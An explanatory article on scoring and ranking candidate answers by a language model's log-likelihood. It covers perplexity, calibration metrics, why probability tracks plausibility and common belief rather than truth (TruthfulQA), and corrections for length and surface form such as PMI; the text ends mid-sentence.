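# Ranking answers by a language model's log-likelihood of statements

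## How a language model gives a statement a probability

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that have learned, from a very large body of writing, to predict which piece of text comes next. A chatbot writes its reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. The same predictions also give a probability to text that somebody else wrote, so researchers can get an answer from a model without asking it a question. They write each candidate answer as a statement, compute the probability the model gives each one, and take the most probable. For the capital of Australia, the candidates might be "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the same sentence with "Sydney", a larger city but the wrong answer.

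### Tokens and the chain rule

Models work on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, usually keeping common words whole and breaking rarer words into pieces. In an example from the lecture notes for *COMS 4705*, a natural language processing course at Columbia University, "undoubtedly" stays whole while "bestest" is split. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens built up from the 256 possible bytes. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it could therefore give a probability to any string of characters.

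Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Scoring a finished sentence involves no choosing among these. The evaluator runs the sentence through the model and looks up, at each position, the probability of the token that actually stands there. By the chain rule of probability, the product of these numbers is the probability of the whole text:

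$$P(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The numbers below are illustrative, not the output of any real model, and they assume that each city's name is a single token.

| Token | Probability in the Canberra sentence | Probability in the Sydney sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| capital | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| of | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Australia | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.3 | 0.3 |
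| Canberra / Sydney | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| . (full stop) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.000000018 | 0.0000000036 |

The model gives the true sentence a probability of only about one in 56 million because a text can open in a vast number of ways. The product is the probability of this exact wording, not the probability that Canberra is the capital.

Products of this kind soon become too small for a computer to store, so evaluators add logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of a text is

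$$\log P(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and with natural logarithms it is −17.83 for Canberra and −19.44 for Sydney. The number closer to zero wins. Every further token can only lower the sum, so longer texts tend to score worse, as the research group EleutherAI notes, and many evaluators divide by length. One such average is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

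$$\text{perplexity}(x)=\exp\left(\frac{-\log P(x)}{N}\right)$$

Both sentences have $N=7$ tokens, and the perplexity is 12.8 for Canberra and 16.1 for Sydney. A perplexity of 12.8 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from about thirteen equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so the Canberra sentence again ranks first.

### Where two sentences part

The first five rows of the table are identical, and they have no effect on which sentence wins. Write $c$ for the shared beginning, $a$ and $b$ for the two answers, and $r$ for whatever follows. The probability of $c$ is in both log-likelihoods and drops out when one subtracts them:

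$$\log\frac{P(c,a,r)}{P(c,b,r)}=\log\frac{P(a\mid c)}{P(b\mid c)}+\log\frac{P(r\mid c,a)}{P(r\mid c,b)}$$

In the example, the city contributes a factor of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the full stop a factor of 0.4/0.2 = 2, which makes the Canberra sentence five times as probable as the other. The full stop matters nearly as much as the city because the score covers the whole sentence, and the answer changes the probability of everything after it. The part the two sentences share cancels exactly when log-likelihoods are compared, but with perplexity it cancels only if both sentences have the same number of tokens, because perplexity divides the log-likelihood by that number.

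A statement's probability also depends on where the answer appears in it. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" start with different words, so the probability of the first token reflects how often a text opens with that city. Anything the model has learned about capitals can affect only the probabilities of the later words.

Trinh and Le (2018) used this split in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, an early application of statement ranking. They tested it on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", they replaced "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and chose the more probable sentence. They compared full scoring, which uses the probability of the entire sentence, with partial scoring, which uses only the probability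 of the words after the inserted candidate. With a single word-level model, full scoring got 53.8% right and partial scoring 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

That gap is about seven questions, and full scoring did better on a smaller set of 60 pronoun problems, so these figures alone would be weak evidence for partial scoring. But *Is Incoherence Surprising* (2021) also reported that partial scoring did better for GPT-2 on the Winograd questions, with 59% against 53% for full scoring.

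Trinh and Le also showed which words most affected the model's choice. They divided each word's probability in the correct sentence by its probability in the incorrect one and looked for the largest ratios. In 97 of 133 cases, the word that decides the question, such as "big" in the trophy sentence, had one of the two largest ratios. Full scoring often failed because of the probability of the candidate itself. In a sentence about Paul phoning George, who wasn't available, the name alone decided the result before the model had reached "available". Partial scoring would be useless for the Australian sentences, because the answer comes last and only the full stop would be left to compare.

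### One question, three procedures

Radford and colleagues used this method for GPT-2 and reached 70.7% on the Winograd questions. On the Children's Book Test, where one of ten words fills a gap in a story, they combined the same two parts, the probability of each word and that of the rest of the sentence given the word. A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) used a slightly different method to answer multiple-choice questions with OpenAI's GPT-3. It gave the model the question as input and compared the likelihood of each option as a continuation, per token for most tasks, so the score covered only the answer. Both methods are still in use, as is asking the model for the answer directly.

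In statement ranking, each answer is turned into a full declarative sentence, and the model processes each sentence separately. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) used an openly available model, gpt-oss-20b, to turn almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions into statements. They instructed it to keep as much of the original wording as possible and write one affirmative sentence per option. They discarded every question where the number of sentences didn't match the number of options. Two other models, used as judges, rated 99% of a sample as keeping the meaning of the question and answer, and one of them rated 95% of the sampled questions as having sentences that all followed one template. The template matters because of the cancellation described above. If one candidate reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the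 other "Sydney is Australia's capital", the comparison partly reflects the difference in phrasing.

Option scoring keeps the question as a question. For a context $x$ and an option $a_i$ with tokens $a_i^1, a_i^2$ and so on, the score is the conditional log-likelihood

$$\ell_i=\sum_{j}\log P(a_i^{j}\mid x,a_i^{1},\dots,a_i^{j-1})$$

The evaluator chooses what goes into $x$. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a version that leaves out the list of options, one that lists the options and scores their full texts, and one that lists them with letters and scores only the letters.

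Prompted choice follows the format of a multiple-choice exam. The input contains the question, the options and a request for the answer. The model writes a reply, and a program searches the reply for a choice.

| Procedure | What the model's input contains | What the evaluator reads off |
|---|---|---|
| Statement ranking | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." and nothing else; then, in a separate run, the sentence with "Sydney" | Log-likelihood or perplexity of each whole sentence |
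| Option scoring, options hidden | The question and the word "Answer:", followed by "Canberra"; then the same with "Sydney" | Log-likelihood of the city's name, given the question |
| Option scoring, options shown | The question, the list of both cities and "Answer:", followed by each name (or each letter) in turn | Log-likelihood of the name or letter, given the question and the list |
| Prompted choice | The question, the lettered list and an instruction to reply with a letter | The letter in the text that the model writes |

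When the list of options is left out of the input, their order cannot matter, as *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) points out, because no two options appear in the input together. For the same reason, this format cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above". *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, describes this limit as absolute. Statement ranking has the same limit. For example, "The capital of Australia is none of the above" is a poor sentence whatever the other options are.

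Scoring the letters is similar to prompted choice. If the model writes its most probable token at each step and its reply opens with a bare letter, that letter is the one with the highest score. But the reply may open with something else. Bondielli and colleagues allowed replies of up to 15 tokens, searched them for a letter or the text of an option, and counted replies with more than one answer as errors. They also found that adding a single space after the prompt's final colon led several models to stop without answering. Prompted choice and statement ranking differ in more than such details. In their tests, accuracy rose far more steeply with model size for prompted choice than for statement ranking.

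The models that had trouble with the space were base models, which have learned only to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning as further training on instructions and questions, each paired with a suitable response, which produces a model that answers users. A base model hasn't been trained to do this, so an evaluator who wants it to choose an answer has to write the prompt so that the answer is the natural continuation. Bondielli and colleagues ended the prompt for instruction-tuned models with a question, and the prompt for base models with an unfinished sentence about the letter of the correct answer. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in over 100 languages, uses a different procedure for each kind of model. It scores the options for base models without listing them in the prompt, and has instruction-tuned models write their answers. Statement ranking works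 on both kinds without any change, because a statement is ordinary text that doesn't call for a response.

Much of the method's appeal is that it can rank answers without an answer key, further training, or a written reply that a program might misread. An answer key is needed only to grade the ranking. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) used option scoring for 1,500 questions in graduate mathematics. They note that the score is deterministic, whereas a written reply can vary with the way the evaluator samples it. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities. Raimondi and colleagues could not get these for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, so they prompted those models for a choice instead.

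### Good order and honest numbers

Picking an answer requires only the order of the scores. Often an evaluator also wants to know how far to trust the pick, and for that the scores have to become confidences. The usual conversion, the softmax, divides the exponential of each candidate's score by the sum over all the candidates:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j)}$$

If $s$ is the log-likelihood, Canberra gets 5/(5+1), or 0.83. If $s$ is the average per token (−2.55 against −2.78), Canberra still wins, but with only 0.56. Qian and colleagues remark that only the unnormalised scores yield true probabilities of the model, which favours 0.83, but even that is the probability of one text given that the text is one of these two. No formula can guarantee that 83% of such picks are right, because that is an empirical matter.

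There are thus two properties to test. Discrimination is how well a score places correct answers above incorrect ones. Its standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{correct}}>s_{\text{incorrect}})$$

Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect answers score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs that match a correct answer with an incorrect one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

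Calibration is agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, though nobody can tell from its confidence which answers are the wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

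$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model gives ten answers at confidence 0.9 and seven are correct, and ten at 0.6 and six are correct, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. The expected calibration error (ECE) is their average, 0.1. The result depends on how the evaluator groups the answers into bins, a weakness that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress.

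The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to both a right answer and a wrong one, its Brier score is (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. Lower is better, and assigning 0.5 to each would give 0.25. The score reflects both calibration and discrimination, as *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) notes, so a bad score alone doesn't show which is at fault.

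A score can rank answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose five correct answers each have a confidence of 0.99 and five incorrect ones each have 0.95. Every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, so AUROC is 1. But the average confidence is 0.97, and only half the answers are right. With all ten in one bin, the ECE is 0.47. The Brier score is 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 that results from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. That constant confidence has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

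AUROC does not detect the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that any rescaling that preserves the order leaves AUROC unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for this reason, since the confidences in that study are often on the wrong scale. Mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0 would make the ten overconfident answers perfect on every measure, but an evaluator needs an answer key to find that mapping.

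## What the probability of a sentence measures besides truth

Rescaling a model's confidences against an answer key can correct them when they are on the wrong scale, but it doesn't help when false statements rank above true ones. That can easily happen, because a language model learns to predict what people write. The truth of a sentence affects its probability only by affecting whether people write it, and people write novels and jokes, repeat each other's mistakes, and leave out facts that everybody knows.

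Linguists met a similar problem with grammar. In 1957 Noam Chomsky used "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" to show that a sentence can be grammatical even if hardly anyone would have had a reason to say it. Linguists who wanted to learn about a model's grammar from its probabilities therefore had to work out what else affects those probabilities. Much of what they found also applies to judging truth from probabilities.

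### Messages and grammar

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, start from how text comes about. A writer has a message $m$ to express, and either puts it into words by the rules of the language ($g=1$) or makes an error on the way ($g=0$). Different messages and different errors can produce the same string of words $s$, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

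$$P(s)=\sum_{m}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

$P(m)$ is the probability that somebody expresses the message $m$, $P(g\mid m)$ is the probability that its wording has grammaticality $g$ (either grammatical or ungrammatical), and $P(s\mid m,g)$ is the probability that the wording is exactly $s$. For simplicity, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has only one grammatical wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages, even though they describe the same event, and the choice between them is part of $P(m)$.

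If errors are rare, a grammatical sentence is about as probable as its message. For an ungrammatical sentence $s'$ that is one error away, a penalty is added:

$$\log P(s)\approx\log P(m)$$

$$\log P(s')\approx\log P(m)+\log\varepsilon+\log A$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the small chance of an error, and $A$ depends on how many errors are possible and how probable the messages nearest to $s'$ are. Subtracting one line from the other removes $\log P(m)$ and leaves only the penalty. This is the reason to test models on minimal pairs, pairs of sentences that convey the same message and differ by a single error, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump".

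Hu and colleagues illustrate the framework with eight strings, made by combining "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2 gave these three higher probabilities on average than the other five, but it gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". In the framework, this can happen because people on Earth talk about the one moon far more than about several. If the message about one moon is 1,000 times as probable as the message about several, and a given slip happens once in 100 sentences, then "The moon emerge", which is one slip away from "The moon emerges", is about ten times as probable as "The moons emerge".

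Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, with two base models for each language. The first prediction is that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair should be correlated across pairs, because both sentences express the same message. If probability depended only on grammar, all ungrammatical sentences would have roughly the same probability, close to zero. The correlation was strong in both languages. It generally weakened as the two sentences differed more in meaning, as measured with a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.

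They also predicted that the difference in log-probability between the two sentences in a pair would correlate with the difference in how acceptable people find them. Using seven-point ratings from earlier studies, they found this correlation in both languages. They expected it to be weaker for loosely matched pairs, and it was in English, but they found no clear decline in Chinese. The Chinese set was small, with 213 pairs against 1,883 in English, and its pairs varied less in how closely they matched.

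Hu and colleagues' third prediction was that there need not be a good probability threshold for separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, because the messages in a mixed pool differ so much in probability. Some critics had argued that such a threshold should exist if probability reflected grammar. Hu and colleagues pooled the English sentences and measured how well five scores, some adjusted for length or word frequency, separated the two groups. The AUROC never exceeded 0.75. When each sentence was compared with its partner, the models gave the grammatical one the higher score about 80% of the time. Both figures are shares of correct comparisons, so matching the sentences gave a modest gain.

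### From grammar to truth

Hu and colleagues make no claim about truth, and extending their framework to it is an inference. In statement ranking, the rival answers $a$ and $b$ are normally both grammatical, so each is about as probable as its message:

$$\log P(s_a)-\log P(s_b)\approx\log P(m_a)-\log P(m_b)$$

The two sentences in a grammatical minimal pair have the same message, so the difference in their log-likelihoods reflects the penalty for the grammatical error. Candidate answers have no such error, and their messages differ, because two sentences with the same message would be the same answer. The difference in their log-likelihoods therefore reflects only how often people say each thing.

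Matching the wording still helps a lot. In the Australian example, the shared beginning cancels, so it doesn't matter how often people discuss the country, and the comparison depends on how they finish the sentence. Suppose 700 of 1,000 writers finish it with Canberra, 200 with Sydney and 100 with something else. A perfect predictor of text would rank Canberra first, at 3.5 times the probability of Sydney. If 700 wrote Sydney and 200 wrote Canberra, it would rank Sydney first. Better prediction of text can't correct that error, since it only brings the model closer to what people write.

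Grammatical errors are rarer than correct forms, so the correct sentence in a well-matched pair should have the higher probability. Whether factual errors are also rarer depends on the subject. Most people who name the capital of a country presumably get it right, but on some subjects the error is more common than the correct answer, and we can't tell from the score alone which is the case for a given question.

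The probability of a sentence also depends on how common the names in it are. Hu and colleagues point out that a good model should give "He went to the store" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store", because an uncommon name makes the message less common. When the candidate answers are names, the more familiar one has a similar advantage whether or not it is correct, as the sentences about Paul and George showed for full scoring. People can also word one answer in several ways, which divides its probability among those wordings (surface form competition).

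A true statement about an obscure village, which may appear once or never in the training text, can be less probable than a false statement about London. We therefore shouldn't expect a single log-likelihood cut-off to separate true statements from false ones across subjects. Statement ranking avoids part of this problem by comparing only the candidates for one question.

### Plausible and true

Log-likelihood might be better described as a measure of how well a statement fits what usually happens than as a direct measure of truth. Psychologists and linguists call this fit semantic plausibility. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Mistral, Falcon and MPT). They computed the log-likelihood of each sentence in a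 pair and counted how often the plausible one scored higher. They also had people's ratings of the same sentences, which let them compare the models with human judgment.

| Difference within the pair | Example | Models correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible or impossible | "The teacher bought the laptop" / "The laptop bought the teacher" | 93–97% | 100% |
| Typical or less typical | "The actor won the award" / "The actor won the battle" | 91–93% | 99% |
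| Usual or unusual roles | "The nanny tutored the boy" / "The boy tutored the nanny" | 71–82% | 95% |

Each sentence in the first and last rows has the same words as its partner, so the frequency of single words can't be used to tell them apart. The models did well when one version was impossible, such as a laptop buying something. They did much worse when both versions were possible but only one was usual. Choosing between rival answers to a factual question is often closer to this harder case.

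Wording also influenced the scores, including whether a sentence was active or passive, which has nothing to do with how likely the event is. On the pairs with nannies and boys, the instruction-tuned versions generally did somewhat worse than the base versions, and much of the gap came from active sentences.

A second experiment by Kauf and colleagues found a weakness in scoring whole sentences. It used sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", which makes sense after a sentence about the girl dressing up as a canary, but not after one about a cute child. A model passed the test if the score was higher in the sensible context. The models passed in 90% to 99% of cases when scored on the key word alone (here "beak"), but in only 76% to 84% when scored on the whole sentence. They adjusted quickly after the unexpected word, and in some cases the words that followed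 were even more probable in the wrong context than in the right one. Similarly, when statements are ranked, if a false answer comes early in a long statement and the rest agrees with it, the later words may partly offset the answer's low probability.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe was better than the model's probabilities at recognising ungrammatical sentences, but worse at picking the more plausible of two grammatical sentences. This fits the decomposition of a sentence's probability into grammar and message, since a score for grammar alone lacks information about the message.

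Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, also found a distinct representation of grammaticality inside 25 models. They list word frequency, sentence length, plausibility and world knowledge among the influences on a string's probability. An evaluator who uses probability to judge which statements are true relies on world knowledge outweighing the other influences.

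Even a perfect measure of plausibility would not measure truth. "The boy tutored the nanny" describes something unusual, but it may be true of a particular household. Venus takes longer to rotate once than to orbit the Sun, though people don't expect this of a planet. Plausible statements can also be false, such as the claims that Sydney, Australia's largest city, is its capital and that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

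The things people say most often are also not always the most plausible. Kauf and colleagues mention reporting bias, the tendency to pass on what is new or unusual and leave out what is ordinary. For example, a newspaper reports the aeroplane that crashed and ignores the thousands that landed safely. A model trained on such reports could overestimate the share of flights that crash, even if every report was accurate.

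### Falsehoods that people repeat

Falsehoods that many people believe cause the most trouble for statement ranking, because people find them plausible and often write them down. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this case. It defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that has a high likelihood in the text a model learned from. As a model learns its training text better, it should make fewer multiplication errors but produce imitative falsehoods more often.

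The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. They dropped the questions that the model consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 similar questions without trying them on the model. Each question has several true and several false reference answers. A statement counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so claims that hold only within a tradition, such as astrology, count as false. An outside checker saw one true and one false answer for each of 100 questions and disagreed with 7% of the labels.

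In the main version of the test the models wrote their own answers, but Lin and colleagues also used likelihoods. They gave the model the question, after a standard prompt of unrelated trivia questions, and computed the likelihood of each reference answer separately. In the terms used so far, this is option scoring with the options hidden. With $T$ for the true reference answers and $F$ for the false ones, the score for a question $x$ is the share of the probability that falls on the true ones:

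$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\sum_{a\in T}P(a\mid x)}{\sum_{a\in T\cup F}P(a\mid x)}$$

If two true answers have likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.01, and two false ones have 0.05 and 0.02, the score is 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. In a simpler version, MC1, only one of the answers is correct, and the model is right if it gives that answer the highest log-likelihood.

By this measure, no model did significantly better than random guessing, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 12% lower than a related model with 125 million. The models' written answers followed the same pattern. Human judges rated 37% of answers from the smallest GPT-3 as true, against 20% from the largest. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The small model's answer is true largely because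 it avoids the question. Such vagueness explains part of the trend in written answers, since the share of informative answers rose from 73% for the smallest model to 98% for the largest. But the likelihood scores also fell with size, and models don't write answers for that test.

Lin and colleagues considered another explanation, that they had found odd phrasings that confuse large models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form, and larger models did better on these new questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Larger models in the GPT-J family also did worse on the original questions, although nobody had chosen the questions to make those models fail. These results make odd phrasing an unlikely cause, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't rule out weaknesses related to the questions' meaning.

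The prompt mattered at least as much as model size. The largest GPT-3 gave true answers 58% of the time with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, 20% with the standard prompt and 12.5% with a harmful one. A human participant reached 94%. The same model could therefore answer quite differently depending on the kind of text it was continuing. Statement ranking gives the model no such context. A sentence about a broken mirror could come from an encyclopedia, a novel or a list of superstitions, and the probability the model assigns it reflects all of these possibilities.

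### Later models and flaws in the test

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues already reported that the decline in likelihood-based scores with size reversed among the largest of some newer models. These were InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences; Gopher, whose training text came more from high-quality and scientific sources; and an Anthropic model with a built-in prompt for honesty. The rise was so slow that extending it in a straight line would have given an InstructGPT model with $10^{20}$ parameters a score of only 48%.

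Progress was much faster than that. In January 2025, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version of the test with one true and one false answer per question, both visible to the model. It judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance. It also reported that performance no longer declined with model size, even for base models. Base models still did substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, so further training evidently contributes something that predicting text does not, and an evaluator who ranks statements with a base model doesn't get that benefit.

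*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), which studied the confidence that models state in words, also found that accuracy rose with size in every model family. Only models with fewer than a billion parameters fell below chance on TruthfulQA. One of them, Qwen2.5-0.5B, got 22.4% right, where guessing would give about 26%. Common misconceptions thus still mislead models, but now only the weakest do worse than guessing. The models were answering prompts, however, so these results don't show how they would rank bare statements.

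Public rankings are little help in judging how the best current models perform. LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA* leaderboard ranks Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE first with 77.5%, followed by IBM's Granite 3.3 8B with 66.9% and Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini with 66.4%. All three are open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and they are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

High scores on TruthfulQA also need careful interpretation, because the form of an answer can reveal whether it is true. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that simple rules could in theory get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice questions with the question hidden. The version with two answers was meant to fix this. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then trained a basic classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations. Without seeing the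 question, it identified the true answer with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Negation was the main clue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is partly to be expected in a test about misconceptions, since the right response to a myth is often "no".

These clues affect a likelihood ranking differently from a classifier, because the ranking isn't trained to use them. The true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be slightly longer, which lowers their summed log-likelihood and probably puts them at a disadvantage in the ranking. This could have lowered the likelihood-based scores of 2021. It is unlikely to explain why those scores fell as models got larger, because larger models predict each token better, so the extra words should lower the log-likelihood less.

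In HaluEval QA, a test that pairs accurate answers with invented ones, the length bias favours the accurate answers instead. Namjoo and colleagues found that the accurate answers average 2.3 words and the invented ones 11.2, so ranking by summed log-likelihood should do very well on that test simply because it favours short answers.

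## Correcting the score for length, wording and common answers

A bias towards short answers looks like knowledge on HaluEval QA, where the accurate answers are short, but it lowers accuracy on tests where the correct answers are longer. Evaluators therefore often adjust the log-likelihood before they compare candidates. They divide it by the number of tokens, bytes or characters, or compare the answer's probability with its probability in a neutral context. These methods and the unadjusted sum can give different answers the highest score, even with the same model output.

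### Long answers and short ones

Suppose an answer of two tokens has a log-likelihood of −3.0 and a rival of five tokens has −4.0. For a question $x$ and an answer $a$ with $n_a$ tokens, the sum and the average per token are

$$s_{\text{sum}}(a)=\log P(a\mid x)\qquad\qquad s_{\text{token}}(a)=\frac{\log P(a\mid x)}{n_a}$$

On the sum, the short answer wins by −3.0 to −4.0. On the average, the long answer wins by −0.8 to −1.5.

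The sum of the token log-probabilities has the clearer meaning, because it is the log-probability of the exact text, but every extra token lowers it. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, had models choose from short lists of descriptions. In one list, "moves" was a single token while "stays still" was three, which gives "moves" an advantage unrelated to the object being described.

Averaging over tokens removes this handicap for longer answers but can put shorter ones at a disadvantage. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) looked at verbs whose singular form takes two tokens and whose plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the two-token form always had the higher average, probably because the beginning of a word often makes its ending almost certain. Suppose a one-token word has a log-probability of −3.0, and the two tokens of another word have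 −4.0 and −0.2. The two-token word ranks higher because its average is −2.1, although the model gives it only 30% of the probability of the one-token word. Huynh rejected the average because it replaces a bias towards short options with one towards predictable options.

Some evaluators report both. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) does so because the vocative, the noun form used to address someone, is on average 0.46 tokens longer than the ordinary form it is compared with.

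When statements differ in length, averaging over the whole statement also stops the shared words from cancelling. Suppose two statements share a beginning of five tokens with log-likelihoods of −2 each, and their answers have two and five tokens at −1 each. The answers are equally good per token, but the statements average −1.71 and −1.50. The longer one ranks higher only because it has more tokens to dilute the improbable beginning. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging over the answer alone.

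The average also depends on the tokenizer. As EleutherAI points out, two models could give every string the same log-likelihood and still have different averages, because they split the strings differently. Its Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for testing language models, therefore divides by the number of bytes, $b_a$:

$$s_{\text{byte}}(a)=\frac{\log P(a\mid x)}{b_a}$$

An answer's length in bytes is the same for every model. For this reason, *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, measures the predictability of whole texts per byte. *Global PIQA* also divides by bytes when it scores base models. Others divide by characters, which gives the same result for plain English text.

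The number of characters in an answer has little to do with how hard it is to predict, though, so dividing by it can favor an answer just because of its spelling. *OLMES* gives the example of BoolQ, where every answer is "yes" or "no". Both words are single tokens, so there is no length bias to correct, but "yes" has one more letter. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.54 and "yes" 0.46. If we count the space before each word, as *OLMES* does, "no" scores −0.205 per character and "yes" −0.194, so the less probable answer wins. Some models did slightly better on BoolQ with this rule, which *OLMES* treats as accidental.

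Scripts also differ in how many bytes they use per character. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes and a Latin letter one. If a model assigns the same probability to a sentence's Khmer translation and its translation in a Latin script, the Khmer version looks more predictable per byte because its probability is spread over more bytes. This distorts comparisons between languages but rarely matters within one question, since the candidate answers usually share a script.

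*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) offers one explanation for why dividing by length would improve accuracy. Tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent, so the number of tokens in an answer roughly indicates how improbable the answer is in general. On this view, dividing by length crudely corrects for how common an answer is, which one can also measure directly.

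### Common answers and competing wordings

Suppose that after the question about Australia's capital, a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.40 and "Canberra" 0.35. Both are single tokens in this example, so correcting for length doesn't change their order. But "Sydney" is a far more common word in general. After a neutral text such as "Answer:", the model gives "Sydney" 0.020 and "Canberra" 0.002. The question therefore makes "Sydney" 20 times as probable and "Canberra" 175 times as probable, so ranking the answers by this ratio puts "Canberra" first.

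The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the question and the answer. With $u$ for the neutral context, the score is

$$s_{\text{PMI}}(a)=\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(a\mid u)}=\log P(a\mid x)-\log P(a\mid u)$$

GPT-3's developers used a version of this rule on a few tests. Holtzman and colleagues turned it into a general method and gave a reason for it, which they called surface form competition. In their example, a model is asked what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle", and only the whirlpool bath makes sense. If the prompt doesn't list the options, the model may well give a high probability to "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which leaves less for "Whirlpool bath". "Puddle" can then score highest even if most of the model's probability goes to baths of some kind. They also report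 that GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

The correction helps because an unusual wording is also improbable in the neutral context. "Whirlpool bath" starts with a low probability, and the question raises it a great deal. Bayes' theorem gives another way to see this:

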